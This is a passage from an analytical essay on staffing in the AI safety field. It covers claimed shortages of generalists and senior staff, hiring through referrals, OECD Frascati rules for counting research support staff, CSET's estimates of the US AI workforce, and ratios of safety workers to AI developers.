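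80,000 Hours gives good reasons to want such knowledge in senior staff. They often have to make decisions on a leader's behalf, and a team that expects a catastrophe within ten years will set its budget differently from an ordinary charity. It adds that busy organisations hesitate to spend time on training. If that is the main reason, some of the shortage comes from a lack of time to train people.

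Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, argued that employers with so many strong applicants don't behave as if they were short of staff. He pointed out that when technology companies urgently needed people during the pandemic, they hired quickly and trained those who weren't a perfect fit. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that many applicants have great credentials but lack the right knowledge and skills, and that organisations can absorb only a limited number of new people.

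Nick answered that in that case organisations should invest in middle managers and training. His view is close to that of Topaz and colleagues, who count people who manage staff and run training as generalists. A lack of management capacity can explain both why good applicants fail to find jobs and why the field needs more managers. As with grantmakers, hiring more juniors could worsen this shortage for a while.

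### Referrals

Most people in the first set of interviews said or implied that they usually hired generalists through personal contacts. Employers could therefore never hear of a well-qualified person from outside the field. In a comment on Marais (2026), *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, the hiring manager Ben West said he valued referrals because he could ask trusted people for a "highly skilled generalist" and know they would apply a standard he agreed with. He admitted the drawback was that he didn't hire from outside his circle.

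Hiring through referrals probably makes the shortage look worse than it is, but doesn't create all of it. Some employers who advertise openly apparently do find good people they had been missing, such as the manager with 20 promising candidates in each round. But several people in the first study said that their open rounds had brought few applications, or applicants without the right knowledge.

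Hiring between safety organisations can also hide a shortage, because the organisation that fills its vacancy reports no problem while the one that lost the employee has to start looking. Employers are trying to search more widely. According to De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, the headhunting service ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates. Those searches covered more than generalists, but they suggest that a lack of known candidates is not the main difficulty. Kairos is testing a shared database called Talent Commons, which would let organisations see promising people that others had trained or rejected.

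### Pay and the cost of getting in

Low pay seems unlikely to explain a shortage of junior staff, given how many people apply. Kairos offered generalists a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its senior jobs paid $140,000 to $195,000, or up to $270,000 in the Bay Area. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that experienced managers could still earn more elsewhere, so pay may well limit the supply of senior candidates. Zurek also thinks better salaries draw some university organisers into technical research, which would reduce the supply of future field-builders.

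The unpaid effort it takes to get a first job may be a bigger obstacle than the salary. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months treating paid work as a side project while she redesigned pages for two AI safety organisations without pay, took courses and went to events. Advisers kept telling her the field needed her skills. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

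A reader of Marais argued that people wouldn't have to work unpaid for months if demand for generalists were really huge, and that the field should instead say it lacks highly skilled generalists. Part of the confusion comes from the word "generalist", which Marais uses for a specialist in anything except research or policy, including web designers. Topaz and colleagues mainly mean people who can run projects and organisations. A shortage of those people does little to help specialists such as web designers find paid work.

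Unpaid entry work also favors people with savings. In the follow-up study, seven of the professionals trying to change careers no longer felt able to continue. If some of them could have done the jobs that stayed unfilled, the field was losing generalists it had already helped to train.

### A shortage of senior people

The most serious rival explanation is a shortage of senior candidates. The people Linnik and Ismaili interviewed saw plenty of motivated junior candidates but too few with years of experience in management, operations or policy. 80,000 Hours reports that in two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, employers had the most trouble filling senior posts such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. Zurek describes a choice between junior candidates who share the mission and senior candidates who don't.

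The same problem affects research. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mostly about technical work, and found that organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise juniors. The organisations therefore hired only people who needed little supervision, and relied on references from colleagues they trusted. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* likewise reports that people who can lead work independently are the hardest to find, and its examples include engineers.

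If both findings are right, seniority may matter more than whether a role is in research, with shortages in both research and non-research roles. None of the headcounts described so far divides the field by seniority. The results of the 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours don't divide very well into research and non-research either. Employers found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Of these, only chief of staff is clearly a generalist role.

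Research managers make the comparison even harder, because they plan projects, motivate researchers and review papers but often do little research themselves. Topaz and colleagues would probably call them generalists, while a count by job title might include them among researchers. If research managers can take over much of the supervision, part of the shortage MATS found is a shortage of generalists.

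Seniority can't fully explain the shortage. Many programme managers aren't especially senior, yet one expert told 80,000 Hours that good ones were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people were interested. Six of the ten jobs Kairos advertised were senior, but the other four were for generalists or a research manager. The evidence best supports a shortage of people who can run things with little supervision and already understand the field. The evidence for a shortage of non-research staff in general is much weaker, even though more than half of the vacancies in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* had no research tag.

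### The first Generator Residency

The Generator Residency tests a more hopeful view that capable junior people can learn these jobs quickly. The first group came to Berkeley in June 2026 for about eleven weeks and received $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their projects. Some residents worked as chiefs of staff, one piloted training for new managers, and two organised a workshop for experienced professionals who wanted to enter the field. Another two planned an eight-day programme in Washington for technical people interested in policy.

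At least two of the 27 worked on projects that look more like research, including benchmarks for the welfare of AI models. A count by programme would list both as non-research fellows, even though at least part of their time would fall under research if counted by task.

Kairos later called the first group successful but published no figures on how many residents had found jobs. The organisers had hoped to place most of those looking for work within 12 months of the programme's end, so the results can't be fairly judged until August 2027. If all 27 residents wanted jobs and 14 got them, the residency alone would supply more generalists than the 5 to 10 a year that Topaz and colleagues estimated for existing field-building programmes. These hires would directly relieve the shortage that employers describe only if they filled vacancies that had been open for months, rather than newly created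 junior posts.

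## How research statistics and AI workforce studies treat support staff

Every headcount study has to decide whether an accountant at a safety nonprofit is an AI safety worker, and most have done so without stating a rule. Government statisticians face the same problem when they count the people who work in science, and they have an international standard for research and development (R&D) statistics, the seventh edition of the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. The first common guidelines came from a 1963 meeting in Frascati, Italy, between national experts and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The manual's rule on support staff is more precise than that of any AI safety headcount, but it applies only to research, so it leaves out much of the AI safety field.

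### Direct and indirect support

The manual divides R&D personnel into three groups. Researchers are professionals who create new knowledge. Technicians carry out scientific and technical tasks, such as running experiments, writing programs or conducting surveys, normally under a researcher's supervision. "Other supporting staff" are the craftsmen, secretaries, administrators and clerks who take part in research projects or work directly with them.

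People are grouped by the work they do, whatever their job title, degree or seniority. Someone with the title "researcher" who mainly runs equipment for a colleague's project is a technician. Managers who plan the scientific side of a project are researchers, while those who mainly handle money and personnel are supporting staff. By this rule, a research manager who plans projects and reviews papers is a researcher, not a generalist.

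Support staff count only if they serve research directly. An accountant who manages one research team's budget counts, but a large company's general accounting branch does not, even if it handles the budgets of several research projects. Security guards, cleaners, canteen workers and central finance, personnel and computing departments are also excluded. This is similar to the division between "soft" and "hard" operations, except that a lawyer or accountant who works only for a research team would count.

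A country's R&D spending still includes the cost of the excluded staff, which makes spending per person look higher than it is. Spain's statistics office, INE, reports spending of about €130,000 per researcher in 2024, but that figure also covers technicians, supporting staff and a share of canteen costs.

To calculate full-time equivalents (FTEs), statisticians divide the hours a person spends on R&D by the hours in a normal full-time year. Someone who works 40% of full-time hours for half the year, and spends 60% of those hours on R&D, counts as 0.12 FTE. Nobody can count as more than 1 FTE. Under OECD guidance, statisticians should check whether anyone below 0.1 FTE contributed enough to be included.

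That threshold could greatly change the number of academics in Hilton's estimate. If Leech's roughly 100,000 computer scientists each spent 0.5% of their time on relevant work, their work would total 500 FTEs, but each person would fall far below the threshold, so the count could drop to zero. If 500 of them instead did relevant work full-time, all 500 would count.

The manual's definition covers more trainees than Hilton's did. Doctoral students who receive a salary or grant for their research count as researchers, and other people on research grants can count too. MATS fellows would therefore probably be included, each for the fraction of the year they spent there. The staff who run the programme would be included only if they planned research or supported it directly, so the result could be the reverse of McAleese's count.

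### The organisation of 20 under the Frascati rule

Applied to the invented organisation from the start, the rule gives a range.

| Staff | Treatment | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 technical researchers | In | 9 | 9 |
| 3 policy researchers | In if they do original research, out if they mainly advise legislators | 0 | 3 |
| 2 communicators | Out | 0 | 0 |
| 2 programme managers | In if they plan the fellows' research or support it directly | 0 | 2 |
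| 4 operations staff | In if they directly support research projects | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 9 | 18 |

Even the first row is less certain than it looks, because routine product testing is not R&D under the manual, but developing a new kind of test can be. AI safety headcounts would normally include both an engineer who invents ways to find dangerous abilities in AI models and one who runs the same tests on every new model. Under the manual, the first is a researcher, but the second might not be.

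The operations staff are hard to classify because the organisation is small. The manual contrasts an accountant who serves one team with an accounting branch that serves many. A single accountant who handles three research grants, a fellowship and the office lease falls between the two. If three of the four operations workers do finance, payroll and legal work for everyone, a strict statistician would leave them out and count the fourth only if that person worked on research projects.

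Research statistics explicitly exclude handing out research grants from R&D, so an R&D count would leave out all 30 to 60 grantmakers in Hazell's estimate, along with the people who only process their grants. The closest rule for lobbyists and campaigners excludes policy advice, media work, public relations and close support for legislation, which would also leave out most of Green-Lowe's 55.75 advocates. These exclusions make sense for a count of researchers, but they don't help decide how many people work on AI safety, or whether an advocate's assistant should count.

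A study of the whole field could still use the distinction between direct and indirect support. It would list the kinds of work that count, such as research, advocacy, field-building and grantmaking, then add people who directly support a particular project and leave out central services. Under this rule, the three people in finance, payroll and legal work at the invented organisation would not count, and it would have 17 workers if its fourth operations worker supported one of its projects.

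### How many support staff researchers usually have

On average, 68% of R&D personnel across the OECD and the European Union are researchers, the OECD (2026) reports. That is about 1.47 R&D workers in total for each researcher:

R&D personnel per researcher = 1 ÷ 0.68 = 1.47

Spain's figure is similar, at 1.6. Elsewhere the share of researchers ranges from 88% in Sweden to 55% in Switzerland, and China reports 42%. Switzerland has about six times as many technicians and supporting staff per researcher as Sweden. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of research each country does. Some could also come from classification, since the manual acknowledges that, despite the written rule, employers sometimes rely on job titles and other records that are easy to find.

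Hilton's estimate of 400 direct workers and 800 people in complementary roles implies 3 total workers per direct worker. China's ratio is about 2.4. At the OECD average, 400 researchers would have only about 190 other staff. The real difference is larger, because technicians are among the other staff in the Frascati figures, while Hilton would have counted many of them as direct workers. On the other hand, his ratio included central finance and personnel staff, and many safety organisations employ people to run courses and events. His 800 could be right, but AI safety would then have an unusually high proportion of support staff for a research field.

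Topaz and colleagues' ratio of ten researchers to one other worker is unusually high. It means about 91% of the workforce does research, a larger share than in Sweden. Either the field has few support staff, or the count leaves out those at universities and AI companies.

### From 28 million AI workers to 519,000

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy centre at Georgetown, has measured the American AI workforce under two very different definitions. The earlier study, *The U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus and Mutis, 2021), identified 54 occupations whose members worked on AI or could do so with minor training. It counted everyone in those occupations, 14 million people in 2018, or about 9% of American workers.

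About 6.3 million of the 14 million workers were outside the two technical groups. A "product team" of 4.4 million included project managers, management analysts, legal support workers, graphic designers, data entry keyers and managers of health services. A "commercial team" of 1.9 million covered marketing, purchasing, logistics and sales engineering. The product team also included 186,000 aircraft mechanics, because Gehlhaus and Mutis thought mechanics could learn to build or repair AI-enabled machines. The two researchers wanted to know how many people the country could draw on for AI work, so they included many who had never done any.

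The newer study, *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), counts people who currently build AI systems. It estimated that the United States had about 519,000 of them in March 2026, or 0.3% of workers. When it applied the earlier definition to current data, it got nearly 28 million.

| Definition | Data | American workers |
|---|---|---|
| 54 whole occupations | Census survey, 2018 | 14.0 million |
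| Technical occupations among the 54 | Census survey, 2018 | 7.8 million |
| 54 whole occupations | Online worker profiles, 2026 | Nearly 28 million |
| AI development jobs | Online worker profiles, 2026 | About 519,000 |

The current totals differ by a factor of 54. Excluding non-technical occupations explains only a small part of the gap, because it would have reduced the 2018 total by a factor of 1.8. If the proportions are still similar, the remaining factor of 30 comes from counting only people who build AI, rather than everyone whose occupation might involve building it. The rise from 14 million to 28 million isn't a reliable measure of growth, since the two figures come from different kinds of data.

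Some non-technical people remain in the 519,000. In explaining its new definition, CSET counts a project manager on a team that develops AI but leaves out a database administrator who provides general cloud services. If the team did R&D, the Frascati rule would probably also count the manager and exclude the administrator. The two rules differ on the team's own accountant. Frascati would count the accountant for directly supporting research, but CSET would not, because the accountant doesn't contribute to the technical development of an AI system.

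The new definition isn't entirely consistent. It requires specialised knowledge, but CSET's experts labelled job advertisements using a table that includes jobs that clearly contribute directly, even if they need no technical AI knowledge. This makes it easier to include project managers and could also bring in other staff on AI teams.

The total also depends on how accurately CSET's classifier identifies AI development jobs. Rathinam and Kinoshita's accuracy figures imply that, in a test set of 108 advertisements, it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs but wrongly accepted 7 of the other 63. AI development jobs are much rarer in the full dataset of 484.6 million advertisements. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of those advertisements, about 485,000 of the 1.6 million it identified would be mistakes.

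They then assumed that AI development makes up the same share of an occupation's workers as of its job advertisements. For example, about 52% of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, so roughly 52% of employed data scientists would count. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs. Fast-growing work tends to make up a larger share of vacancies than of existing staff, so the estimate of 519,000 could be too high.

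### Comparing safety staff with AI developers

People often compare the number of safety workers with the number of AI developers to show that safety is neglected. The comparison is useful only if both counts treat support staff the same way. The table compares McAleese's figures with CSET's. The first row subtracts a fifth from his count of technical staff to allow for support staff, the same invented share as before.

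| Safety workers | AI workers | Same rule? | AI workers per safety worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 technical staff, without support | 519,000 developers | Roughly | About 1,080 |
| 1,104 people, including advocates and support | 519,000 developers | No | About 470 |
| 604 people at technical organisations | 28 million in AI-related occupations | No | About 46,000 |

The last row is the most misleading because it compares people who already work on safety with people who might be able to work on AI. A fair comparison with the 28 million would require counting everyone who could do safety work after minor training, which nobody has done.

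Even the first row is approximate. McAleese's figures are worldwide but CSET's cover only the United States, so the true worldwide ratio is probably higher. McAleese may also have missed many academics and company staff, and counting them would lower the ratio. Some American safety researchers train AI models themselves and would be among the 519,000, but too few to affect the result. All three ratios support the claim that far more people build AI than work on making it safe.

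Within companies, a mismatch can change the conclusion more easily. Olson's 3.4% compares 373 safety staff with more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies. The larger number includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, while the smaller one apparently covers only people in safety roles. If 40% of the employees, or 4,400 people including the safety staff, do technical work on AI, there are 1.5 other employees for each technical worker. Counting support staff for safety work at the same ratio would raise the safety total from 373 to about 933.

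| Safety side | Company side | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 373, without support | 11,000, with support | 3.4% |
| 373, without support | 4,400, without support | 8.5% |
| 933, with support | 11,000, with support | 8.5% |
| 933, with support | 4,400, without support | 21% |

The two matched comparisons give the same answer, while the mismatched ones differ by a factor of six. The 40% share of employees doing technical work is an invented figure. If the share were a quarter, the matched result would be about 14%, and if it were three fifths, 6%. Leaving support staff out of both sides of the comparison is safer, because including them requires guessing how much of the company's support work goes to safety teams. Salespeople, for example, presumably do little for those teams.

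Company headcounts also go out of date quickly. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* put Anthropic's staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. Dividing McAleese's 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic by that number gives 0.8%, but his figure was nine months old and left out support staff. If 40% of the 5,000 did technical work, the 40 FTEs would be 2% of technical staff. That would still be too low if Anthropic had hired more safety researchers since his count.
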